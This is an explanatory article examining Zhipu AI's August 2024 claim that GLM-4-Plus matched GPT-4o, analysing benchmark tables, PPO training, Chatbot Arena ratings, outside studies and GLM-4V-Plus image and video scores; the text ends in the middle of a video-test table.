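# Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus and its claimed parity with GPT-4o (August 2024)

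## What did Zhipu announce in Barcelona, and what exactly did it claim?

GLM-4-Plus is a large language model, a program that learns to write text from a very large body of existing text. The Chinese company Zhipu AI launched it in late August 2024 at KDD, an academic data mining conference in Barcelona, and claimed that it matched GPT-4o in language and text ability. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. GPT-4o handles text, images and sound, and can hold a spoken conversation.

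Claims of this kind rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Zhipu's technical report of June 2024, describes several common ones. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in history, computer science and many other subjects. MATH has 12,500 competition problems, 5,000 of them in the test set. In HumanEval, the model writes short programs, which are tested automatically. AlignBench is a model-judged benchmark, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 683 queries in Chinese.

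Developers publish tables of such scores because customers cannot inspect a closed model, and a shared test lets them compare a newcomer with the market leader. Developers also choose which tests and rivals to include, so the tables are sales material as well as evidence.

### Zhipu and its earlier claim about GPT-4

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019. It grew out of the work of the Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Since July 2025 the company has called itself Z.ai outside China.

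GLM stands for General Language Model, a design that the Tsinghua researchers published in 2021. They train the model to fill in passages removed from a text. In late 2021 the team began training GLM-130B, which has 130 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), aiming to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Training finished in July 2022 after 400 billion tokens, or word pieces. The success of ChatGPT then led the team to build chat models, and it put ChatGLM online on 14 March 2023.

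Zhipu was open about following OpenAI. In *GLM*, a 2024 slide deck, Tang paired ChatGLM with ChatGPT, the image generator CogView with DALL·E, and the programming model CodeGeeX with Codex. On the same slide, Tang wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown that Chinese research was a generation behind. The AI news site Maginative wrote that Zhipu needed to shake off "notions that it is merely an OpenAI copycat".

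That remark came in a report on GLM-4, which Zhipu launched at its first developer day on 16 January 2024. Chief executive Zhang Peng said GLM-4 was roughly 60% more powerful than its predecessor and was approaching GPT-4 on language benchmarks. The slides from the day, Zhipu AI's *智谱AI技术开放日* ("Zhipu AI technology open day"), listed GLM-4's scores as percentages of GPT-4's: 94% on MMLU, 91% on MATH, 85% to 90% on IFEval (a test of following instructions) and 105% on AlignBench.

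For MMLU and MATH, Zhipu used the scores of the GPT-4 of March 2023, and for IFEval and AlignBench those of the version of June 2023. OpenAI had since brought out GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu did show GPT-4 Turbo on three slides. GLM-4 trailed it slightly on AlignBench and on long texts; in calling outside software functions it came out ahead in Chinese and slightly behind in English. The English academic tests left it out. Zeng and colleagues filled that gap in June, when they published scores for the January model and for an improved version from May:

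| Model | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 86.4 | 52.9 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 84.7 | 64.3 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 86.7 | 73.4 | 88.2 |
| GLM-4 (January 2024) | 81.5 | 47.9 | 72.0 |
| GLM-4 (May 2024) | 83.3 | 61.3 | 78.5 |

The January claim held up reasonably well against the original GPT-4 but poorly against GPT-4 Turbo, the model OpenAI was selling at the time. On MATH, GLM-4 reached 74% of GPT-4 Turbo's score. The May version beat the original GPT-4 on five of the six academic tests in the report, all but MMLU, but still trailed the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo on all six. It did better in Chinese, where it tied with that GPT-4 Turbo on AlignBench at 8.00 out of 10 and led on long documents, 84.0 to 82.1.

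The Chinese results call for caution because the team behind GLM had itself built AlignBench and the long-document test, and because scores varied with the set-up. The January model scored 7.88 on AlignBench in the launch slides. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reported 7.75 in April, and the model scored 7.66 in June on a revised version of the test. That spread is close to 3%, larger than many of the differences such tables show.

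The June report barely mentions GPT-4o. It includes GPT-4o in a comparison of how well models call outside software functions, where GPT-4o scored 82.94 and GLM-4 scored 81.76. Zhipu did not make a broad comparison with GPT-4o until Barcelona.

### The launch and its wording

KDD 2024 ran in Barcelona from 25 to 29 August, according to HKU IDS's *Expanding One's Horizons and Scope of Research* (2024), a conference report from the University of Hong Kong. Accounts of the launch differ by a day. *MLLM(三)| BigModel平台正式上线Plus系列全家桶*, a developer's post on Volcengine, gives 28 August, while KrASIA, which translates articles from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, gives 29 August. Beijing is six hours ahead of Barcelona in summer, so an evening announcement on the 28th would explain the difference, but neither account gives a time.

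Zhipu launched GLM-4-Plus at KDD, an academic conference. It had done something similar earlier in the year at ICLR, a machine learning conference, where Zhang's *Zhipu GLM* presented GLM-4 in a session for exhibitors. Zhipu's ties to KDD were closer. In *Generative AI Day*, Tang, Dong and Vazirgiannis (2024) describe a full-day event at the conference to which they had invited speakers from Zhipu and Amazon, among others. Tang is Zhipu's co-founder.

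Zhipu presented three new models: GLM-4-Plus, a language model; GLM-4V-Plus, which could interpret images and video; and CogView-3-Plus, which generated and edited pictures. It also publicised the open release of a larger version of its video generator, CogVideoX, and made a small language model, GLM-4-Flash, free to use.

The most visible new feature for the general public was a "video call" in Qingyan, Zhipu's chat app, which Zhipu switched on for some users on 30 August. Users point their phone's camera at something and talk about it, and the app answers aloud and handles interruptions. The 36Kr reporter Zhou Xinyu found it useful as an English and mathematics tutor but less reliable in the kitchen, where it recognised a bag of Luckin coffee but explained how to store the bag instead of the coffee.

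Zhipu made the claim in one sentence of its Chinese launch text, which the news site Laoyaoba reposted. It wrote that GLM-4-Plus is *xiangdang* (相当, "comparable" or "about equal") in language and text ability to GPT-4o and to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the largest open model from the US company Meta. The word does not specify how close the models are, and in the benchmark table Zhipu included with the claim, most of GLM-4-Plus's scores are a few per cent below GPT-4o's.

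Tang had used the same word before, in the slide deck, which calls the May version of GLM-4 *xiangdang* ("comparable") to GPT-4 Turbo in mathematics and code, among other things. On MATH, that model achieved 84% of the April GPT-4 Turbo's score and 95% of the November version's. Zhipu evidently used "comparable" even for a gap that a user with hard mathematics problems would notice.

The sentence also covers only language and text, not speech or vision, so it is narrower than a claim to have matched GPT-4o as a product. Zhipu used different wording for other abilities, saying that its long-text performance stood "shoulder to shoulder" with the international state of the art, its image and video understanding was "among the front rank", and CogView-3-Plus came "close to" the best image generators. KrASIA's version, that the model's "language understanding rivals GPT-4o", changes the meaning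 slightly, because the Chinese sentence covers more than understanding.

### What Zhipu disclosed about the model

Developers could use GLM-4-Plus through Zhipu's online platform from launch day, at 50 yuan (about US$7) per million tokens. Baidu, a larger Chinese rival, charged 30 yuan for input and 60 for output on its Ernie 4.0 Turbo. GLM-4-Plus had a context window, the most text the model can take in at once, of 128,000 tokens or roughly 300 pages, the same as GLM-4 had in January.

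Zhipu did not disclose the model's size, the amount or sources of its training data, or the computing power used to train it. It also did not release the weights, the parameters outsiders would need to run the model on their own machines. The June 2024 report had put GLM-4's training data at around ten trillion tokens, but no such report followed for GLM-4-Plus. The release notes in Zhipu's public repository, *GLM 4*, go from the June report directly to a different model in April 2025.

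Zhipu described the training in two sentences. It said that a more precise mixture of long and short texts had improved reasoning over long documents. It also said that it had used PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and synthetic data built with the help of "a large number of models".

Synthetic data is training text that a model produces. It is inexpensive, and a developer can generate more of whatever is scarce, such as worked solutions to hard problems, but errors in the generating model pass into the new one unless the developer filters them out. Zhipu had experience with such methods. Zeng and colleagues mention a technique in which the model criticises its own mathematical answers, and the developers use those criticisms to select training examples. Yet in the same report they found authentic human prompts and interactions, as opposed to model-generated responses, "vital to the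 alignment quality" at the stage where a model learns to answer from examples. Both can be true if the synthetic text was used in a different stage or subject, but Zhipu did not say where it was used. Zhipu also published no comparison with the same model trained without synthetic data, so KrASIA went too far in concluding that GLM-4-Plus had "proven" the worth of AI-generated data.

### How PPO works

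PPO stands for proximal policy optimization. Hou and colleagues, most of them at Zhipu, describe how the company applied it to earlier ChatGLM models. They start with a model that has already learned to answer from human-written examples. Annotators read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one; the team gathered 221,866 such comparisons. With these it trains a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number. Training minimises

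$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's.

Then, in each round of the training loop, the language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another learned component estimates the expected score, according to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026). The actual score minus the expected score is the advantage, $\hat{A}$. The training program makes the word choices in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

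The "proximal" part is a limit on each step. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a word under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ within a narrow band around 1. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2, and the model chose a word with a probability of 10% in an answer that turned out well. Raising that probability improves the objective up to 12% and no further. Without a constraint of this sort, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) points out, the update would be far too large.

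Hou and colleagues add a second restraint, a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. They need it because the reward model is imprecise. The better of their two versions matched human judges on only 65% of test pairs. Even with the penalty, training caused the model to stop giving its name, calling itself "an AI assistant" instead, and to produce broken data formats, so the team mixed some ordinary training on human-written examples back in.

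PPO works with any score, so it could help with mathematics and code, where the developer can score an answer by checking whether it is correct or whether the program passes its tests. The model can then try many approaches and gets credit for whichever ones succeed, including some that aren't in any textbook.

The gains look different when people judge the answers. Hou and colleagues had people compare a 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM before and after PPO on 400 Chinese instructions. In creative writing, the PPO version won 40% of comparisons and lost 8%. In mathematics, it won 16% and lost 14%, almost no gain. In programming, it won 22% and lost 6%, but those questions mostly asked for practical guidance, such as how to install software. The team noted that its reward model still had trouble detecting errors in code. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), a later study of this kind of training, found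 that extra data and computing power soon stop helping and that larger models benefit less.

Zhipu nevertheless credited PPO with improving GLM-4-Plus in mathematics and algorithmic programming and bringing it closer to human preferences. Zhipu's own earlier results suggest that preference scores would have done little to improve mathematics and programming. It had most likely added a score for correctness by August, though it did not describe one.

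## How close were the scores, and did outside testers agree?

In the table Zhipu published at the launch, GPT-4o scored higher than GLM-4-Plus on six of seven language tests, but never by more than 2.4 points out of 100. The scores below are as KrASIA printed them. The last column, calculated from these scores, compares GLM-4-Plus's number of wrong answers with GPT-4o's.

| Test | Task | GLM-4-Plus | GPT-4o | Ratio to GPT-4o | Wrong answers |
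|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBench | Chinese queries, with GPT-4 as grader | 83.2 | 83.8 | 99% | – |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 86.8 | 88.7 | 98% | 17% more |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 74.2 | 76.6 | 97% | 10% more |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 50.7 | 51.0 | 99% | 1% more |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | 45.8 | 45.5 | 101% | 1% fewer |
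| NaturalCodeBench | Programming tasks from real users | 50.4 | 52.3 | 96% | 4% more |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check, such as a word limit | 79.5 | 81.9 | 97% | 13% more |

AlignBench has no entry in the last column because its grader scores answers from 1 to 10 instead of marking them right or wrong.

GLM-4-Plus scored 3.5 points higher on MMLU and 12.9 points higher on MATH than the May version of GLM-4. Zhipu's launch claim also covered Llama 3.1 405B, which GLM-4-Plus beat on five of the seven tests. The widest margin was 83.2 to 60.7 on AlignBench, which uses Chinese queries. GLM-4-Plus beat Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on all seven tests but lost to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five.

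GLM-4-Plus's largest deficit in the table was to Claude on GPQA, where it scored 50.7 to Claude's 56.4. KrASIA gives the ratio of these scores as 85%, but 50.7 divided by 56.4 is 90%. A Claude score of 59.4 would produce 85%, so a single wrong digit may explain the mismatch. GLM-4-Plus trailed by about six points if the printed score is right, or about nine if the printed ratio is right.

Zhipu published a separate table for long texts:

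| Test | GLM-4-Plus | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Chat (out of 10) | 8.8 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| InfiniteBench, English multiple choice | 85.1 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| Ruler | 93.0 | – | – | 95.8 | 91.5 |

GLM-4-Plus had the best InfiniteBench score of any model listed. Ruler, a set of artificial long-text tasks, has no GPT-4o score, so the two models can be compared on only two long-text tests, of which GLM-4-Plus narrowly lost one and narrowly won the other.

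### What a ratio of 98% means

A ratio of scores makes two high-scoring models look closer than a ratio of errors does. On MMLU, GLM-4-Plus reached 98% of GPT-4o's score, but it got 13.2% of the questions wrong, against 11.3% for GPT-4o. MMLU has roughly 14,000 test questions, so GLM-4-Plus made about 1,850 mistakes to GPT-4o's 1,580, or 17% more. The difference between the two ratios grows as scores approach 100. A model that scores 98 has 99% of the score of a model that scores 99, but makes twice as many mistakes. Near 50, where GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4o both scored on GPQA, the two ratios show almost the same relative gap.

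Some of the gaps are also too small to mean anything. A test is a sample of the questions its makers might have chosen, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. If two models score $p_1$ and $p_2$ (as fractions) on $n$ questions, the standard error of the gap, its typical size from luck alone, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the gap between the two models is 0.4 points on MMLU, and the actual gap of 1.9 points is nearly five times as large. On the full MATH test of 5,000 problems, the standard error is 0.9 points and the gap is 2.4. GPQA has only a few hundred questions. If it had 400, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and the 0.3-point gap between GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4o would amount to about one question. The formula treats the two models' results as independent, but both models answered the same questions and tend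 to miss the same ones, so the true error is usually somewhat smaller.

GPT-4o's lead on NaturalCodeBench is about eight problems out of 402, which could easily be due to chance. So could the gap on IFEval, which has around 500 prompts, and GLM-4-Plus's 0.3-point lead on LiveCodeBench. Chance is a poor explanation only for the gaps on MMLU and MATH, and GPT-4o won both.

The five models in Zhipu's table all scored between 85.9 and 88.7 on MMLU, with GLM-4-Plus nearer the bottom of the group than the top. But these scores were all close to the ceiling, and scores that high are a poor guide to how much models differ on other tests. For example, *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a later model from the same company, gives MMLU scores of 90.0 for GLM-4.5 and 90.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in English, GLM-4.5 scored 26.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 42.3.

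### Who ran the tests, and who wrote them

Zhipu ran some of the tests itself and took other scores from elsewhere. According to its launch text, which Laoyaoba reposted, an asterisk marks "reproduced results". KrASIA's version of the table has no asterisks, so its readers cannot tell the two kinds apart. Mixing them was normal practice for the company, as in June, when Zeng and colleagues took rivals' scores from technical reports or tested the models through their public interfaces. The mixture adds noise because a developer usually publishes the score from a set-up that suits its model, while a rerun uses somebody else's prompts, and a change of prompt can easily move a score by a point or two.

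The table also lists "GPT-4o" without specifying the version, though OpenAI had released a second one on 6 August, three weeks before GLM-4-Plus launched. The GPT-4o scores for MMLU and MATH, 88.7 and 76.6, match those OpenAI published with the original version in May, so Zhipu probably compared its model with that version on at least those two tests.

At least two of the seven language tests, AlignBench and *NaturalCodeBench* (2024), came from Zhipu's own circle. Researchers at Zhipu and Tsinghua built NaturalCodeBench, choosing its Python and Java problems from what users had typed into online coding services. The long-text comparison relies more heavily on tests from this circle. It uses LongBench-Chat, from the GLM team, and InfiniteBench, which KrASIA credits to another Tsinghua researcher, Liu Zhiyuan, and his team.

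A company that writes a test knows what scores well on it, and can train its model accordingly without copying any questions. The results give little sign that this helped GLM-4-Plus against GPT-4o. Its lowest ratio in the language table, 96%, was on NaturalCodeBench, and it also lost narrowly on AlignBench and LongBench-Chat. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) used an earlier ChatGLM as one of three models to screen the queries for *AlignBench*, and discarded the half that the three handled best, which if anything put Zhipu's model at a disadvantage.

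AlignBench's use of GPT-4 as its grader is a larger problem than its authorship. GPT-4 drafts the reference answers, people correct them, and GPT-4 then scores each new answer against its reference, which is fixed at 8 out of 10. Liu and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 3,200 answers from eight models. When people rated one of two answers higher, GPT-4 did too about 75% of the time. Each model's average GPT-4 score correlated almost perfectly with its average human rating (0.998).

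The eight models behind that figure ranged from GPT-4 to a small Chinese adaptation of Llama 2, and almost any sensible grader would rank such a varied group correctly. The figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 can separate two models whose averages are 0.06 marks apart. Liu and colleagues also warn that model graders tend to favour long answers and answers like their own. The bias towards similar answers would help GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as the grader.

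Contamination could have distorted any of the scores. Test questions circulate online and end up in training text, so a model can recall answers instead of working them out. Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Arena*, note that developers can also inflate scores on fixed tests by training on similar material. *NaturalCodeBench* found that models with close scores on HumanEval, an older and better-known programming test, could differ widely on its own problems, and suggested that some developers had tuned too narrowly to HumanEval. Zhipu's heavy use of synthetic data adds to the concern because model-written exercises can reword a test question, and a filter that looks for exact matches will miss such rewordings.

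The reply is that most of these tests were standard and public, and that OpenAI's training data came from the same internet. Five of the seven had no connection with Zhipu. LiveCodeBench, the only test on which GLM-4-Plus came out ahead, keeps adding new contest problems so that models cannot have seen them in training. This works only for problems newer than a model's training data. Still, leaked answers should have helped most on the oldest tests, MMLU and MATH, and GLM-4-Plus did clearly worse than GPT-4o on both.

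### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena avoids both difficulties. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Chiang (2024) contrasts this use of fresh questions and human preferences with fixed tests such as MMLU, which have known answers. Developers cannot collect the Arena's questions in advance. But Yin and colleagues point out that persuasive or flattering wording can win votes for a wrong answer.

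The site turns votes into ratings. LMSYS, in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), described a move from Elo, the chess system that adjusts ratings after every game, to a Bradley–Terry model, which fits one rating per model to all the votes together. The new ratings were more stable and came with confidence intervals. In either system, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$:

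$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The ratings below are for multi-turn conversations and come from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) as of 16 October 2025. The win rates are calculated using the formula.

| Model | Rating | Votes | Expected win rate against GLM-4-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1348 ± 7 | 15,018 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1338 ± 7 | 6,864 | 54% |
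| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1337 ± 6 | 20,531 | 54% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1324 ± 7 | 8,231 | 52% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 1310 ± 9 | 4,876 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1310 ± 7 | 15,350 | 50% |
| GLM-4 (May 2024) | 1257 ± 14 | 1,640 | 42% |

GPT-4o's May version leads GLM-4-Plus by 27 points. Combining the two margins of error gives a range of about 16 to 38 points, so the lead is real, but it is small. GPT-4o would win about 54 of every 100 decided votes, and someone who used both models for an afternoon might well not notice the difference. GPT-4o's August version leads by 14 points, which is only just outside the margin of error.

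Voters rated GLM-4-Plus exactly level with the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, so by this measure Zhipu had caught up with the model OpenAI was selling just before GPT-4o. An updated GLM-4-Plus from January 2025 scored 1332, close to GPT-4o, but that score was based on only 854 votes and had a margin of error of 19 points either way.

The overall ratings, which also include single questions, appear to be closer. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the site's table from 22 June 2025, lists a Zhipu model at 1289 with 27,788 votes and an OpenAI model at 1300 with 117,747. Judging by the developers' names, the vote counts and the neighbouring entries, these are very probably GLM-4-Plus and the May GPT-4o. An 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of just under 52%. The site also publishes a ranking that corrects for style, meaning an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and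 bold type. With that correction, the OpenAI model rises from 43rd place to 35th and the Zhipu model falls from 50th to 56th, so some of GLM-4-Plus's appeal to voters evidently came from the style of its answers.

Another Chinese model passed GPT-4o in the Arena before GLM-4-Plus. TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) reported on 17 October that Yi-Lightning, from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, had overtaken the May version of GPT-4o and ranked sixth in the world. Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI's founder, called it the highest-placed Chinese model, which means GLM-4-Plus ranked below sixth seven weeks after its launch.

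### Research papers that tested both models

Yin and colleagues replaced the human voters with language models. Sixty-six models answer questions in nine subject areas and vote on one another's answers, with the votes of highly rated models counting for more. The team used many judges because a single one can be badly biased. When Llama 3 70B judged a group of 15 models alone, it ranked itself first, but the full panel ranked it ninth.

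GLM-4-Plus came fifth overall with 89.8, ahead of GPT-4o's May version at 87.2 and its August version at 83.6. This is the outside test most favourable to Zhipu's claim, but the lead over the May version comes almost entirely from social reasoning, where GLM-4-Plus had the top score of 100 and GPT-4o had 77.8. Across the other eight subjects, GLM-4-Plus averaged 88.6 and the May version 88.4. GPT-4o was ahead in algebra, probability, geometry and physics, which fits the MATH result in Zhipu's own table, while GLM-4-Plus led in logic, biology, chemistry and general conversation. A newer GPT-4o, which OpenAI was running in ChatGPT in September 2024, came first with 94.0.

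The two models were level in Chinese factual knowledge. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 41 models on 3,000 short questions. The team works for Alibaba, which makes competing models. GLM-4-Plus answered 58.7% correctly and GPT-4o 59.3%, a difference well within sampling error. GLM-4-Plus declined to answer 7.4% of the questions and got 33.9% wrong, while GPT-4o declined 1.4% and got 39.3% wrong. GLM-4-Plus therefore scored higher, 60.9 to 59.7, on the paper's combined measure, which also counts accuracy on the questions a model attempts.

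GLM-4-Plus was far ahead on questions about Chinese culture, 56.5 to 39.4. GPT-4o offset this with small leads on society and on life and art, and the other three topics were practically tied. He and colleagues had discarded questions that four strong models all answered correctly. Both GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4o were among the four, so the screening should not have favoured either one.

The clearest result against parity comes from *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a paper that carries Zhipu's name and was co-written by both of its founders. *LongBench v2* contains 503 multiple-choice questions about long English documents, from 8,000 to two million words. Human experts with a search function and 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right, and guessing would give 25%. GLM-4-Plus scored 44.3% and the August GPT-4o 50.1%. When told to reason step by step first, they scored 46.1% and 51.2%.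 With so few questions, the standard error is about three points, so a gap of five or six is only suggestive. GLM-4-Plus did beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet without step-by-step reasoning, 44.3% to 41.0%.

Bai and colleagues also asked the questions without the documents. GPT-4o got 33.1% right and GLM-4-Plus got 27.6%, so GPT-4o apparently knew more of the material beforehand or guessed better. The documents added about 17 points to each model's score, so most of GPT-4o's advantage on this test may have nothing to do with reading.

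A further experiment does point to a weakness in handling long inputs. The team used a search tool to find the most relevant passages and gave the models increasingly large selections of them. GPT-4o kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, the limit for both models. GLM-4-Plus showed no significant improvement beyond 32,000 tokens. It did better with a 32,000-token selection than with the full text, so for questions of this kind, Zhipu's customers would have done better to fill only a quarter of the context window.

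## What could GLM-4V-Plus do with images and video?

GLM-4V-Plus read text in pictures better than GPT-4o and roughly matched it on general questions about images, but fell far behind on problems that need college-level knowledge. It beat GPT-4o on both video tests that Zhipu published, but scored clearly lower than GPT-4o on a later test from Yale University. These results are relevant to Zhipu's claim to be "among the front rank" for images and video, not to its parity claim.

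### How the model reads a picture

*CogVLM2* (2024), a paper dated 29 August, is Zhipu's technical account of GLM-4V-Plus, but it mostly covers smaller open models. It gives little information about GLM-4V-Plus beyond its scores and that Zhipu trained it with the same recipe as two of those smaller models, GLM-4V-9B for images and CogVLM2-Video for video.

GLM-4V-9B accepts pictures of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels. An image encoder, a network with 4 billion parameters, divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. An adapter then prepares these vectors for the language model. It includes a 2×2 convolution, which merges each block of four neighbouring vectors into one:

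$$y_{i,j} = \sum_{a=0}^{1}\sum_{b=0}^{1} W_{a,b}\; x_{2i+a,\;2j+b}$$

Here $x$ is the vector for the patch at a given row and column, $y$ is the merged vector, and the four matrices $W_{a,b}$ are learned weights. The language model processes the merged vectors and the words of the user's question as a single sequence.

The merging cuts the number of image vectors in that sequence to a quarter. With patches 14 pixels wide, for example, a full-size picture gives 80 × 80 = 6,400 vectors before the convolution and 1,600 after it. Because a language model relates each item in its input to the others, this cuts the comparisons among image vectors to about a sixteenth. The merging loses some fine detail, since one vector now represents what four did before.

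The team kept the encoder large because it found size critical for recognising Chinese characters. To save money, it left out "vision experts", extra parameters inside the language model that handle only images. GLM-4V-9B therefore uses the same parameters for text and pictures, and the team observed that the two compete, with language performance slipping slightly as the model was trained on images. A similar trade-off in GLM-4V-Plus could explain why KrASIA found it weaker than GPT-4o at understanding text and at multi-turn conversation.

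### How CogVLM2-Video tells the time

CogVLM2-Video takes 24 frames from a video, shrinks each to 224 by 224 pixels, and marks each with its timestamp. If a user asks when a car appears, the model can find the first frame that shows the car and give its timestamp. The order of the frames alone would not show how many seconds passed between them.

With 14-pixel patches, each frame takes up 64 places in the sequence after merging, and all 24 take up 1,536, slightly fewer than one full-size still. But each frame has only a twenty-fifth of the still's pixels, so small lettering is likely to disappear. The frames are also farther apart in longer videos. In a two-minute clip they are about five seconds apart, and the model can miss anything that happens between them.

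A model also has to learn to use the timestamps, so the team built a training set of 30,000 time-related questions. They filtered the material and wrote the questions with help from GPT-4o, the model Zhipu was trying to match.

KrASIA's table of video features lists GLM-4V-Plus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as able to answer questions about time, and GPT-4o as unable to. This is a little harsh on GPT-4o, because developers can include the time with each frame they send it, which gives it much the same information.

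Zhipu did not disclose the size of GLM-4V-Plus, the number of frames it takes, or their resolution. The figures above are for the small models, and the larger one may well have used more frames or a higher resolution.

### Image scores

*CogVLM2* puts GLM-4V-Plus ahead of GPT-4o on three image tests, slightly behind on most others and far behind on MMMU:

| Test | Task | GLM-4V-Plus | GPT-4o | Ratio to GPT-4o |
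|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (out of 1,000) | Reading text in images | 833 | 736 | 113% |
| MMBench | Multiple-choice questions on general image understanding | 84.6 | 83.4 | 101% |
| MM-Vet | Open questions that combine several skills | 71.1 | 69.1 | 103% |
| MMMU | College-level problems with diagrams, charts and other images | 53.0 | 69.2 | 77% |

GLM-4V-Plus has a large lead on OCRBench, where it made 37% fewer errors than GPT-4o and had the best score of the six models in the launch table. That lead fits what is known of the model's design, which has a big encoder and takes high-resolution input. The MM-Vet lead means little, because the test has only 218 questions and a two-point lead is about four questions.

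MMMU problems require a model to read a figure and then apply university-level physics, medicine or economics to it. GLM-4V-Plus scored 16 points below GPT-4o, a gap about seven times the standard error for a 900-question set, and gave 53% more wrong answers. By KrASIA's figures, it came last of the six models, ten points below the version of GPT-4 with vision that OpenAI had released in November 2023.

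KrASIA's table puts GLM-4V-Plus's MMMU score at 99% of GPT-4o's, but the scores it lists, 53.3 and 69.2, give 77%, so readers could easily have missed the gap. Somebody may have copied the 99% from the next column, for the diagram test AI2D, where it is correct (83.6 to 84.6). Some column headings also seem to have shifted, since the scores under MMStar look like MMBench results.

GLM-4-Plus's language scores are also a limited guide to how well GLM-4V-Plus performs. GLM-4-Plus came within a few per cent of GPT-4o on written exam questions, but GLM-4V-Plus did not come that close on MMMU, where the questions include pictures. Zhipu never said that the two models shared a language component.

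### Zhipu's two video tests

GLM-4V-Plus scored 71.2 on MVBench and GPT-4o scored 47.8, a ratio of 149% and by far the largest lead in any of Zhipu's tables. *MVBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test built from 11 public video collections. It has 20 tasks with 200 multiple-choice questions each, mostly on clips of 5 to 35 seconds. The questions cover such things as which way an object is moving or what a person did after picking up the food.

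Small open models also do well on it. Li and colleagues' VideoChat2, built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, scored 60.4, well above GPT-4o. They compared it with OpenAI's earlier vision model, GPT-4V, which scored 43.5. Their results by task show where that difference came from. Five of the 20 tasks use CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated videos in which coloured blocks and balls collide. The averages below for the two groups of tasks are calculated from the individual results.

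| | VideoChat2 (7B) | GPT-4V | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five CLEVRER tasks | 71.9 | 15.2 | 29.5 |
| Other 15 tasks | 56.5 | 53.1 | 27.4 |

About 14 points of VideoChat2's 17-point lead come from the colliding-block tasks. GPT-4V did worse than random guessing on them, which suggests it often declined to choose or picked "not sure", an option in at least one of the tasks. GPT-4o scored only 4.3 points higher than GPT-4V overall, so it probably lost many of its points on the same tasks.

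Training data may have widened the gap. VideoChat2's training set included CLEVRER videos, with questions similar to those in two of the tasks, an overlap Li and colleagues acknowledge. The developers of CogVLM2-Video used the same set, so GLM-4V-Plus may have learned from it too. The direct effect looks modest, since removing CLEVRER from the training data of an earlier VideoChat2 lowered its score by 1.8 points in a test by Li and colleagues.

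General training on video matters much more on this test. The earlier VideoChat2 scored 50.5 when trained on video examples alone and 42.1 when trained on images alone, while nearly doubling the size of its language model added less than half a point. MVBench therefore rewards specialised training on short clips and is a poor measure of how well a model reasons. GLM-4V-Plus did well, scoring almost 12 points above the best open model in the launch table, but its 49% lead over GPT-4o on this test does not make it a much better video model.

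Most of the team behind the other test, *LVBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), worked at Zhipu or Tsinghua, and the team included Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie. They wrote 1,549 multiple-choice questions about 103 YouTube videos averaging 68 minutes. The table gives their results by skill, with Alibaba's open model Qwen2-VL-72B for comparison.

| Skill | GLM-4V-Plus | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
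| Recognising people and objects | 39.9 | 35.9 | 38.0 |
| Understanding events | 35.8 | 30.8 | 41.1 |
| Finding specific details | 34.8 | 35.5 | 38.3 |
| Locating moments in time | 37.7 | 28.3 | 41.4 |
| Reasoning | 40.0 | 33.5 | 46.5 |
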